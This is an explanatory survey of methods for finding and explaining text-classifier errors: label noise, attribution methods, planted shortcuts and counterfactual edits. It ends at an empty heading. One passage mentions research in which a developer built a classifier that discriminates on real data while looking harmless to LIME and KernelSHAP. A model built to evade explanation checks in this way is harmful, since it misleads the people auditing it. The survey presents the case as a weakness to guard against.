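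This method can't rank questions that every model gets wrong, because they don't separate strong models from weak ones. The wrong answers can still help identify suspect questions. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports 107 that twelve models all missed. It considers a question suspect if the models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, although no clinician has checked these cases. Such agreement isn't informative in two-label sentiment classification, because all the classifiers that miss a text necessarily choose the same label.

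### How common wrong labels are

Estimates for well-known test sets range from about 1% to over 20%. Besides the studies above, the table includes *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), in which Brunello, Curaba and colleagues checked part of a logic benchmark by hand.

| Dataset | What the label records | Labels found wrong | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20news | Topic of a newsgroup post | 1.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
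| IMDB | Sentiment of a film review | 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Amazon Reviews | Rating of a product | 3.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| PAWS | Whether one sentence paraphrases another | 6.2% | Nahum and colleagues |
| VitaminC | Whether evidence supports a claim | 8.1% | Nahum and colleagues |
| FOLIO | Whether a conclusion follows from premises | 8.4% | Brunello and colleagues |
| MNBM | Whether a summary is consistent with its source | 16.9% | Nahum and colleagues |
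| BEGIN | Whether a reply is consistent with its source | 21.2% | Nahum and colleagues |

The estimates aren't strictly comparable. Northcutt's and Nahum's teams checked only labels that differed from their models' predictions, so they missed any wrong label that matched the predictions. But Northcutt's team also counted texts as errors when the crowd workers couldn't agree on a label. These made up 430 of the 732 errors it counted in the Amazon sample, and many may be ambiguous rather than mislabelled. Nahum's figures come from only 160 texts per dataset.

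Correcting the labels can change which model looks best. In Nahum's experiment, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a model fine-tuned on texts from the same datasets, fell from second place to eighth out of nine. It had probably learned some of the labelling mistakes, and repeating them raised its score on the original test.

Not all remaining errors come from bad labels, however. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of 15 benchmarks that researchers considered nearly solved. In most of them, more than half of the models' failures came from faulty labels or questions, but genuine failures remained after the cleaning. For example, most of the models, which were leading ones in early 2025, failed a simple question about what "it" refers to when someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink".

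### When annotators have good reasons to disagree

Some texts have no single correct label. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate reasonable disagreement from mistakes. Four annotators decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label they chose. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who wrote them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

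In one example, the text said that newspapers might charge only 5 or 6 cents per preprint, and annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the statement followed from the text and another thought it contradicted the text, but both later rejected their own reasons. The label "neither" remained, because the text gives no maximum price.

The annotators had chosen 878 labels for 500 such items, and 749 survived, an average of 1.5 acceptable labels per item. Much of the disagreement was therefore not due to mistakes. Ordinary datasets should have less of it, because the researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier annotators disagreed. But when a dataset records only one of two acceptable labels, a classifier that picks the other can be marked wrong. Such cases belong in a separate category because repairing the model won't resolve them.

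### Letting a language model do the sorting

Sorting errors by hand is slow, and an LLM can process far more of them than eight volunteers. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents ErrorMap, a procedure that uses an LLM both to describe errors and to create the categories.

For each wrong answer, an analyst model receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting evidence. It then gives a short label to the first major error, on the assumption that later mistakes tend to follow from it.

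The analyst model then groups these labels into categories, starting with one batch and revising the categories as it processes more. After a final review, it assigns every error to a category. It can repeat the process within each category to create subcategories.

ErrorAtlas is a classification of model errors, built by applying ErrorMap to the answers of 83 models on 35 datasets in areas such as mathematics, medicine and programming. It is based on a sample of roughly 7,000 failures, about 10% of the total. Of its 17 top-level categories, the most common are missing a required element (16%), misinterpreting the specification (12%) and faulty logical reasoning (9%).

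Most of the validation also relied on LLMs. A second model accepted about 91% of the descriptions of individual errors. It also chose the assigned category over a random alternative 92% of the time, but this test is easy because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often plainly wrong. On one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the distribution of error types was similar to one that human analysts had reported, though the LLM and the analysts could still have sorted individual errors differently.

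The researchers also reworded the prompt and compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand. In 25 of them, the two descriptions named different errors. The top-level categories were more stable, with 88% reappearing when the researchers reworded the prompt and used a larger sample. Only 52% reappeared when they used a smaller model and half as many errors. ErrorMap is therefore better suited to finding common problems across thousands of answers than to diagnosing a single answer.

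ErrorMap's main limitation for text classification is that it needs answers that include some reasoning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out tasks whose outputs contain no explanation, and they name classification as an example. BERT outputs only a label and its probabilities, and many prompts ask an LLM only for a label. If the whole answer is "negative", the analyst model has no reasoning steps to check for the first mistake. A developer could ask an LLM to reason before choosing a label, but that may change which texts it gets wrong, and the written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the label.

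### Why a category is not a cause

Even when ErrorMap can read a model's reasoning, it can't establish why the model made a mistake. One model had to find all positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001. Its working listed all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1, but its final answer gave only one. The analyst model accurately called this an "incomplete solution set", but that label doesn't explain the omission. The model might have learned from problems with a single answer, or it might have treated the orderings as the same solution.

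The judges of the film and product reviews had even less information, because they saw only the text and the two labels. When they chose "sarcasm", they were describing the review. Sarcasm may be just as common in the reviews that the classifiers got right, in which case it wouldn't explain the errors. De Andrade and colleagues suggest using a sarcasm detector to flag such reviews for the classifier, but they didn't test whether this would correct the errors.

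The toy sentiment model's mistake on "The film was not bad" would go under "negation", and so would the same mistake by a model that ignores "not". A developer could tell the two models apart by deleting "not" and checking whether the logit changes.

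## Which words drove a wrong prediction

Deleting a word and recomputing the logit shows how much that word mattered to one prediction. Attribution methods give every word in a text a positive or negative score of this kind. Programs often display the scores as a heatmap, colouring each word by its score.

In the toy sentiment model, a word's attribution is its weight multiplied by its count. The logit of −2.0 for "The film was not bad" includes −1.8 from "bad", −0.6 from "not" and +0.2 from "film". These numbers don't show that the model can't combine "not" and "bad". A reader has to infer that from other evidence, such as the −0.6 that "not" also contributes in "The film was not good".

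In a neural network, that inference could be wrong. Suppose a second invented model has the same bias and the same weight for "film", but "not" contributes −1.6, "bad" contributes −2.8, and the two together add an extra +2.0. Its logit for "The film was not bad" is also −2.0. This model does combine the words in the right direction, since adding "not" to "The film was bad" raises the logit from −2.4 to −2.0, but the effect is too weak. The original toy model needs a new feature such as NOT_bad, whereas the second might only need more training on negated criticism. Ideally, an attribution method would distinguish the two models, but some of the best-known methods don't.

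### Removing words: LIME and Shapley values

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many copies of the text with random words removed and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the fit as choosing the linear model g that minimises

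Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φ_i z_i.

Here z records which words a copy keeps (z_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it isn't), and f(z) is the classifier's output for that copy. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the linear model simple. The coefficients φ_i are the attributions. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a closed model if the model returns a usable score for each label.

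If LIME fits the logit without a penalty, it recovers −1.8 and −0.6 exactly for the original toy model, because that model is linear. For the second model, the result depends on π. If all copies count equally, "not" gets −0.6 again. The more the fit favours copies that keep most of the words, the closer "not" gets to +0.4, which is the effect of adding it to the rest of the sentence.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a payoff among players. For a text, the method adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each word changes the output. In the second toy model, "not" changes the logit by −1.6 if it is added before "bad" and by +0.4 if it is added after, for an average of −0.6. "Bad" changes it by −2.8 if added first and by −0.8 if added second, for an average of −1.8. These are the same attributions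 as in the original toy model, so Shapley values can't distinguish the two models.

The general formula for word i in a text of d words is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of the other words, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The factorial factor is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order. Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the change in output that meets four conditions: the attributions add up to the total change, interchangeable words get equal shares, a word that never changes the output gets zero, and if two models are summed, each word's attributions are summed too.

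Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the classifier's output for every subset of the text's words, which is over a million subsets for a 20-word text. Programs therefore approximate them. The most common method, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to a sample of word subsets, much as LIME does, but with weights that would give the exact Shapley values if the sample included every subset.

### Gradients and baselines

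Neural classifiers represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how fast the logit changes as each of those numbers changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every token. The gradient × input method multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products.

With word counts in place of embeddings, the gradient for "not" in the second toy model is −1.6 + 2.0 = +0.4, because "bad" is present. The gradient for "bad" is −0.8. Both counts are 1, so these gradients are also the attributions. They show that "not" pushed in the right direction, but they don't add up to the model's output.

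Gradients can also be small for a word that strongly affects the prediction. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, with a slope of only 0.034. Gradient × input at that point is therefore also 0.034, which makes the feature look irrelevant.

Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient over the whole way from a starting point, the baseline x′, to the actual input x:

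IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. Programs usually approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline, which is 0.993 in the example above.

The choice of baseline determines what the attributions explain. With an empty text as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns −0.6 to "not" and −1.8 to "bad" in both toy models. With "The film was bad" as the baseline, "bad" gets zero because it is in both sentences, and "not" gets the whole difference in score, which is −0.6 in the original model and +0.4 in the second. Both baselines are valid, but "The film was bad" is more useful to someone who suspects a problem with negation.

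| Method | Original model: "not" | Original model: "bad" | Second model: "not" | Second model: "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty text | −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Gradient × input | −0.6 | −1.8 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Integrated gradients from "The film was bad" | −0.6 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |

Real text classifiers rarely have an obvious baseline. Developers use an all-zero embedding or the embedding of the padding, mask or unknown-word token. Most points on the line between one of these embeddings and the embedding of "bad" don't correspond to any word, so the model wasn't trained on them.

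### Passing the logit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units of the layer before, and so on back to the tokens. In the basic rule, each unit receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j.

R_j is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j, and Σ_k z_kj is the total contribution to unit j from all units in the earlier layer. The toy model has only one layer, so the rule divides −2.0 into the same −1.8, −0.6 and +0.2 as before, with another +0.2 for the bias.

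This rule keeps the total the same from layer to layer. Networks such as BERT and modern LLMs also multiply and normalise values in ways the basic rule doesn't cover. AttnLRP, a version adapted to these networks, doesn't strictly conserve the total, so that its attributions can reflect the model's computation more closely. Like gradient × input, it needs only one backward pass.

### Comparing the wrong label with the right one

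Each of these methods explains a single number, and for a misclassification the logit of the predicted label is often a poor one to explain. Suppose a news classifier labels an article about the sale of a football club "sport" instead of "business". "Manchester" adds 2.0 to the logit for "sport" and 1.9 to the logit for "business", while "striker" adds 1.2 to "sport" and nothing to "business". An attribution for the "sport" logit ranks "Manchester" first, although it hardly affects the choice between the two labels.

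Contrastive attribution explains the logit of the wrong label minus the logit of the right one. This difference determines the odds between the two labels. If it is 1, the wrong label is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as the right one. "Manchester" now gets 0.1 and "striker" 1.2. The toy sentiment model has a single logit, which already represents the contrast between "positive" and "negative", so only the signs change for its error on "The film was not bad". "Bad" contributes +1.8 towards the wrong label and "not" contributes +0.6.

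In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to LLM failures on four benchmarks, using AttnLRP and small open models from the Qwen3 family. These models generate text, so the researchers compared the first wrong token in an answer with a better alternative at the same position.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Usable failures | Average input length in tokens |
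|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions, such as rules on format | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Tasks with many steps and software tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Programming | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The strict selection excluded most failures. Four LLMs each proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals that at least two LLMs shared. An alternative token had to put the answer back on a correct course, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of all failures had no suitable alternative. The results therefore describe failures where the answer clearly went wrong at one token, which may be easier to explain than the rest.

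On every benchmark except MATH, the heatmap alone explained most of the usable failures. An appendix covering IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus reports 57 usable failures, although the percentages above imply about 145. The heatmap explained 34 of the 57 and didn't help explain the other 23.

For failures that the heatmap didn't explain, the team built attribution graphs, which show how much relevance each token's representation in one layer passes to the representations in later layers. In one case, the model was supposed to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of an opening bracket. The heatmap was inconclusive because the brackets in the prompt weighed considerably against the error. In the graph, the bracket overtook "First" at layer 16. After that, there were large contributions for "First" in layers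 18, 20 and 23 and for the bracket in layers 22 and 24, and those for "First" added up to more. This locates the error in the network but doesn't explain why the contributions for "First" were larger.

On all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was that models gave too little weight to relevant tokens. For example, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, but Qwen3-0.6B put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against this choice, as it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but in Qwen3-0.6B it didn't. Models also gave too much weight to irrelevant tokens, especially in programming and in tasks with software tools.

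These patterns depend on the judgement of whoever reads the heatmaps, who has to decide which tokens were relevant and how much weight they should have had. Two annotators judged whether and how each failure was explained. Before discussing the definitions, they agreed on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases.

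The results were weakest for mathematics, where even the graphs left many failures unexplained. In one, the model had to predict the next digit in "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1. All the numbers it needed were in the text, so the error was in the arithmetic, and attributions to words can't show how a model calculates. Tan and colleagues expect that explaining such errors will require tracing individual neurons.

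The selection problem is much smaller in text classification. A classifier chooses once from a fixed set of labels, so both the wrong label and the reference label are known for every error. With a prompted LLM, a developer can contrast the tokens for the two labels, though labels made of several tokens need more care. The share of failures that the heatmap explained doesn't apply to classification, because writing code and sorting reviews are too different. The method also depends on a correct reference label. If a customer mistakenly marks a complaint as "positive" and the classifier predicts "negative", contrastive attribution will explain a correct prediction as if it were an error.

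### Planting a shortcut to test the methods

An attribution is only useful for debugging if it is faithful, meaning that it identifies the words that determined the prediction. This is hard to check because for most neural classifiers nobody knows which words those were. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this by adding artificial tokens, or shortcuts, to some training texts so that the tokens determined the label. They then checked whether attribution methods ranked those tokens first.

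The shortcuts came in three types:

- a single token that determines the label;
- a token that determines the label only if a second special token is also present;
- a pair of tokens whose order determines the label.

Shortcuts of more than one word also occur naturally. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of the review.

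The researchers used two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The altered training sets were 20% larger than the originals. To confirm that the models had learned the shortcuts, the researchers tested them on texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label. These models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than chance.

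The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for SST-2. It covers BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes words in sequence. "Gradient length" uses the length of each token's gradient vector as its attribution.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
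|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM on two-token shortcuts. Small technical choices also affected the scores. Averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length reduced BERT's score on SST-2 from about 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.45. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which also averaged them, found single-token shortcuts only 12–13% of the time. With integrated gradients, replacing the zero baseline with BERT's mask token raised the score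 for a single token from 0.29 to 0.71.

Gradient length is always positive, so it can't show whether a word pushed the model towards the wrong label or away from it. The experiment covered only short, artificial shortcuts in English, and each result comes from one training run. Even an explanation with a perfect score can be incomplete. A heatmap that highlights both tokens of an ordered pair doesn't show that their order matters, and one that highlights "not" and "bad" doesn't show how the model combines them.

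Later results don't point to one best method either. For 60 of the LLM failures they studied, Tan and colleagues counted how many top-ranked tokens they had to mask before the model stopped preferring the wrong token. They had to mask an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with an older form of LRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient method. The gradient method did worst here, although a simple gradient method had done best on BERT. But the tests and models were different, and Tan and colleagues didn't compare these results with masking random tokens.

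Another approach is to build a model by hand, so that its workings are completely known. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) says this gives firmer guarantees about the model's behaviour, but that language researchers had made little use of it. Bastings and colleagues object that results from such models may not hold for real data. Planted shortcuts are a compromise, since the classifier is ordinary and only part of its behaviour is known. Sarpong and Commey consider them especially useful for text, where many misleading features are words or fixed phrases that a developer can insert. The planted shortcut still has to resemble the one the developer suspects.

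### Why the methods disagree

Attribution methods can give opposite answers for the same prediction. Bastings and colleagues give an example in which BERT classifies a film review and "eastwood" is the most important token by gradient length. The same token ranks last by both LIME and gradient × input, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier relied on actors' names would learn little from these results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

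They argue that most such disagreements arise because the methods calculate different things. Methods can differ in how they define a word's absence, which baseline they use, which path they follow from it, which altered texts they try, or what they conserve between layers. In the second toy model, "not" gets −0.6 or +0.4 depending on these choices, and neither score is wrong. A disagreement is therefore evidence about the model only if the methods were set up with the same choices.

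Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report with any attribution. For a text classifier, the main ones are which logit or probability the attribution explains, whether the units are tokens or whole words, what baseline it uses, how it removes words, and how many samples it takes. When two methods disagree, they advise checking that these details match, then repeating the calculation with more samples, before concluding anything about the model.

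Removing words also creates unnatural texts, such as "The film was not", so a change in the output may come from the damage to the sentence. The choice of replacement token affects the results too. In the planted-shortcut experiment, LIME usually found more of the shortcuts in BERT when it replaced words with the token for unknown words than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT doesn't encounter the mask token during fine-tuning.

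A dishonest developer could exploit this weakness. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a classifier discriminated on real data but not on the unnatural inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations looked harmless.

The usual tests of faithfulness also remove words and check how the output changes, so they too test the model on texts unlike its training data. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this their main drawback. One remedy is to remove the highest-ranked words from the whole dataset, train a new model on what remains and compare it with a model trained after removing random words. This avoids the mismatch, but it requires many rounds of training and no longer examines the original model, whose errors the developer wanted to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution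 as faithful only if it predicts the effect of changes to the input and the model was trained to handle such changes. An ordinary classifier that never saw masked text during fine-tuning would fail the second condition.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they have to judge the faithfulness of an explanation with indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions. Conclusions about faithfulness can therefore vary between tasks and models, and more data alone won't show which method is most faithful.

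Some methods attribute the output to pairs of words as well as single words. One of them, the Shapley–Taylor index, would give the pair "not" and "bad" a value of 0 in the original toy model and +2.0 in the second, a difference that the single-word values don't show. But a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs, so the result is much harder to read than a heatmap. Groups of three or more words can also interact.

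### Are attributions less reliable for errors?

Most tests of attribution methods don't separate right predictions from wrong ones. Bastings and colleagues came close to testing wrong predictions in an additional experiment, in which they planted the shortcut so that it always contradicted the text's original label. A model that followed the shortcut would, for example, call a favourable review negative. The attribution methods did about as well as before. This is encouraging for errors caused by a strong, simple shortcut, but those are probably among the easiest to explain.

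*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attribution methods on models that answer questions about images, separately for right and wrong answers from three benchmarks. The deletion test removed parts of the image in order of importance and measured how likely the model still was to produce its original response. A low score is good, because removing important parts should make the response unlikely. The insertion test started without the image and restored the parts in the same order, so a high score is good.

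All eight methods had worse deletion scores on wrong answers in all three benchmarks. Insertion scores were mixed and often better on wrong answers. On the MMMU benchmark, for example, AttnLRP's deletion score worsened from 0.403 to 0.470, but its insertion score improved from 0.607 to 0.627.

Worse attributions are only one possible explanation. A model that answers wrongly may have relied less on the image and more on the question or on guesswork. Its response would then stay fairly likely even with much of the image missing, which would raise both scores however good the ranking was. The same could happen to a text classifier that predicts "negative" mainly because most of its training texts were negative. No word in the text would explain the error, but a heatmap that rescales the colours for each text could still make some words look important.

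*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports that more accurate LLMs tend to get more faithful attributions, but its evidence is a correlation across only three models, all now old. The paper also compares different models, rather than comparing the same model's right predictions with its wrong ones.

Because there is so little evidence about errors in text classification, developers can at least test the attributions on their own classifier's errors. If "bad" and "not" are said to have caused an error, removing them should reduce the wrong label's lead by more than removing two random words does. This test also has the problem that removing words can leave unnatural text, but it can show that a heatmap has little to do with the prediction.

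Attributions may also fail to reveal that a model learned from wrong labels. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained an image classifier to tell birds from dogs after swapping the labels of 10% of the training pictures. It then compared the classifier's heatmaps for the mislabelled pictures with those from a model trained on the correct labels. The heatmaps were much alike, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods tested. Both models seem to have relied on the same parts of the picture, even though one had learned the wrong label for the animal.

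## Editing the text to test what the classifier depends on

A counterfactual edit, in which the developer changes the text and runs the classifier again, is a more direct test than an attribution score, which sums up in one number how the classifier responds to a word. Counterfactual editing needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a closed LLM.

If an edit changes the correct label, the prediction should change too; otherwise it should stay the same. Some methods instead search for the smallest edit that flips the prediction, regardless of the correct label, to find out what the decision depended on. The toy sentiment model's error on "The film was not bad" can illustrate all three kinds of edit.

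| Edit | Resulting sentence | Correct label | P(positive) | Toy model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The film was not bad | positive | 0.12 | negative |
| Delete "not" | The film was bad | negative | 0.20 | negative |
| Replace "bad" with "good" | The film was not good | negative | 0.80 | positive |
| Replace "not bad" with "good" | The film was good | positive | 0.88 | positive |
| Replace "film" with "plot" | The plot was not bad | positive | 0.10 | negative |

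Deleting "not" makes the remark worse, yet the probability of "positive" rises from 0.12 to 0.20. Replacing "bad" with "good" turns the remark into a complaint, but the prediction flips to "positive", with a probability of 0.80. Changing "film" to "plot" makes almost no difference, as it should. These edits show that the toy model mishandles negation, without anyone having to read its weights.

The same edits can distinguish faults that produce the same prediction. The second toy model from the previous section, which combines "not" and "bad" too weakly, also gives "The film was not bad" a probability of 0.12. Deleting "not" lowers the probability to 0.08, which is a change in the right direction.

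### Testing with edits written by people

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to test texts from ten datasets. The edited versions of a text form its contrast set, a sample of the texts close to the original. Each has its own correct label, which usually differs from the original's. The team had no formula for measuring closeness and relied on the experts to judge which changes were small.

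A classifier is consistent on a contrast set if it labels every text in the set correctly, including the original. Consistency can be far lower than accuracy. The toy model labels "The film was bad" correctly and "The film was not bad" incorrectly, and does the same with "good" and "not good". Its accuracy on the four sentences is 50%, but its consistency on the two pairs is zero.

For 488 IMDB film reviews, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews. The classifier labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of cases. Researchers who hadn't written the edits did about as well on the edited versions (93.9%) as on a sample of originals (94.3%). The largest decline was on DROP, a set of questions that require calculating or sorting facts from a passage, where the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2.

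Recording what each edit changed lets researchers break the errors down by cause of difficulty. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 on questions to which experts had added a reasoning step, but only 47.3 on those where they had changed the order of events. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand took one person about a week or a little more.

The experts worked without looking at a model's outputs, so that the tests wouldn't be tailored to one model. This distinguishes contrast sets from adversarial examples, which are designed to change a model's prediction without changing the correct label. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't show that a model has none, because nobody can write every possible variation.

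CheckList, the method behind the airline sentences that BERT so often failed on, borrows from software testing. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a list of abilities to check, such as negation, names and the order of events, and three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with known labels. An invariance test makes an edit that shouldn't affect the prediction, and a directional test makes one that should shift it in a particular direction. Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled texts, because they only compare predictions before and after the edit.

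The table shows failure rates for sentiment classifiers, including three commercial services as they were in November 2019. An edited text counted as a failure only if the score moved by more than 0.1.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: negated criticism | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
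| Invariance: change a place name | "Cuba" to "Canada" | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Directional: add an insult, so the score shouldn't rise | "You are lame." | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

These rates can't be read as error rates on ordinary text. BERT failed several simple negation tests but was 91.5% accurate on the SST-2 sentences that contain some form of negation. In the test sentences, the model has to rely on the negation because there are few of the other clues to sentiment that real sentences usually contain.

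CheckList helps people find weaknesses. Eighteen participants spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth investigating, while those given CheckList's list of abilities to test and its sentence templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, and participants rated the severity of their own bugs, although a new participant who rated the bugs afterwards gave nearly identical totals.

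### Searching for the smallest flip

Writing edits by hand takes time and depends on someone suspecting the right fault. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, automated the search. Given a classifier f and a text x, MiCE looks for an edit e such that f(e(x)) = y_c, where y_c is a chosen label other than the one f predicted for x. If the prediction is wrong, a developer can set y_c to the reference label and see how the text would have had to differ for the classifier to get it right.

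MiCE first masks the words with the largest gradients and trains T5, a language model that fills gaps in text, to restore them when given the label. It then puts the target label in front of the masked text, so that T5 fills the gaps with words that suit that label. MiCE tries masking different shares of the text, up to 55%, to find a small share that is enough to change the prediction. It samples 15 versions for each share and, if none changes the prediction, keeps the three most promising edits for another round.

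The editing method flipped the prediction for every one of 5,000 IMDB reviews, changing about 17% of the words on average. On newsgroup posts sorted into six topics, it succeeded 99% of the time and changed about 26% of the words. On RACE, which consists of multiple-choice reading questions, it succeeded over 91% of the time but changed about a third of the words, which makes a single cause harder to find.

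One RACE question asks how often Mark went up in George's plane. Mark flew once, then thanked George for "those two trips", joking that they were his first and last. The model answered "twice". After MiCE replaced "two trips" with "tricks" and removed the remark about the first and last time, the model answered correctly. This suggests that the joke misled the model, but more examples are needed to test whether it has a general problem with non-literal language.

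Many edits together can support such a hypothesis. In one glowing film review, MiCE turned the prediction negative by changing the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10 and leaving the praise untouched. Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews in which changing at most 5% of the words was enough to change the prediction. When the aim was a negative prediction, MiCE removed ratings such as 10/10 and 8/10 far more often than expected from their frequency in the reviews. The classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, had apparently learned the same shortcut as the BERT classifiers mentioned earlier.

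MiCE finds one of many possible edits that would flip a prediction, and its edits aren't strictly minimal, since part of an edit might have been enough. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, it changed only about 30% of the words they had changed. This low overlap isn't necessarily a fault, because the people were editing to change the review's meaning rather than the classifier's prediction. The search took about 15 seconds per review, and it requires the model's gradients, so MiCE can't explain a closed LLM.

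MiCE never reports edits that should flip the prediction but don't, though these are just as informative. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) therefore separated writing edits from choosing them. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early LLM, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. A user can ask for one of eight kinds of change, such as negation, deletion or swapping phrases, and mark where to make it. In the paper's illustration, Polyjuice turns "It is great for kids" into "It is great for no one", and a sentiment classifier still predicts "positive".

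Crowd workers produced contrast sets with about 70% less effort when they labelled Polyjuice's edits than when they wrote their own. The best sentiment model scored 93.8% on the original sentences and 84.9% on the edited ones, a drop similar to the one on expert edits. Replacing 2,000 of 6,000 ordinary training sentences with Polyjuice's edits raised accuracy on a set of hand-edited IMDB reviews from 86.5% to 89.7% and barely changed accuracy on SST-2.

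Later papers identified several limits. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions whether Polyjuice's edits reflect the classifier, because the classifier only filters them after they are written. *TIGTEC* (2023) argues that many tasks have no edited pairs to train on. *AutoCAD* (2022) argues that people still have to label the edits, and that hand-written edits can create new shortcuts if annotators keep making the same kinds of change. Newer LLMs can write edits from a prompt without training pairs, but the labels of the edited texts may still be wrong.

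### Two shortcuts in inference data

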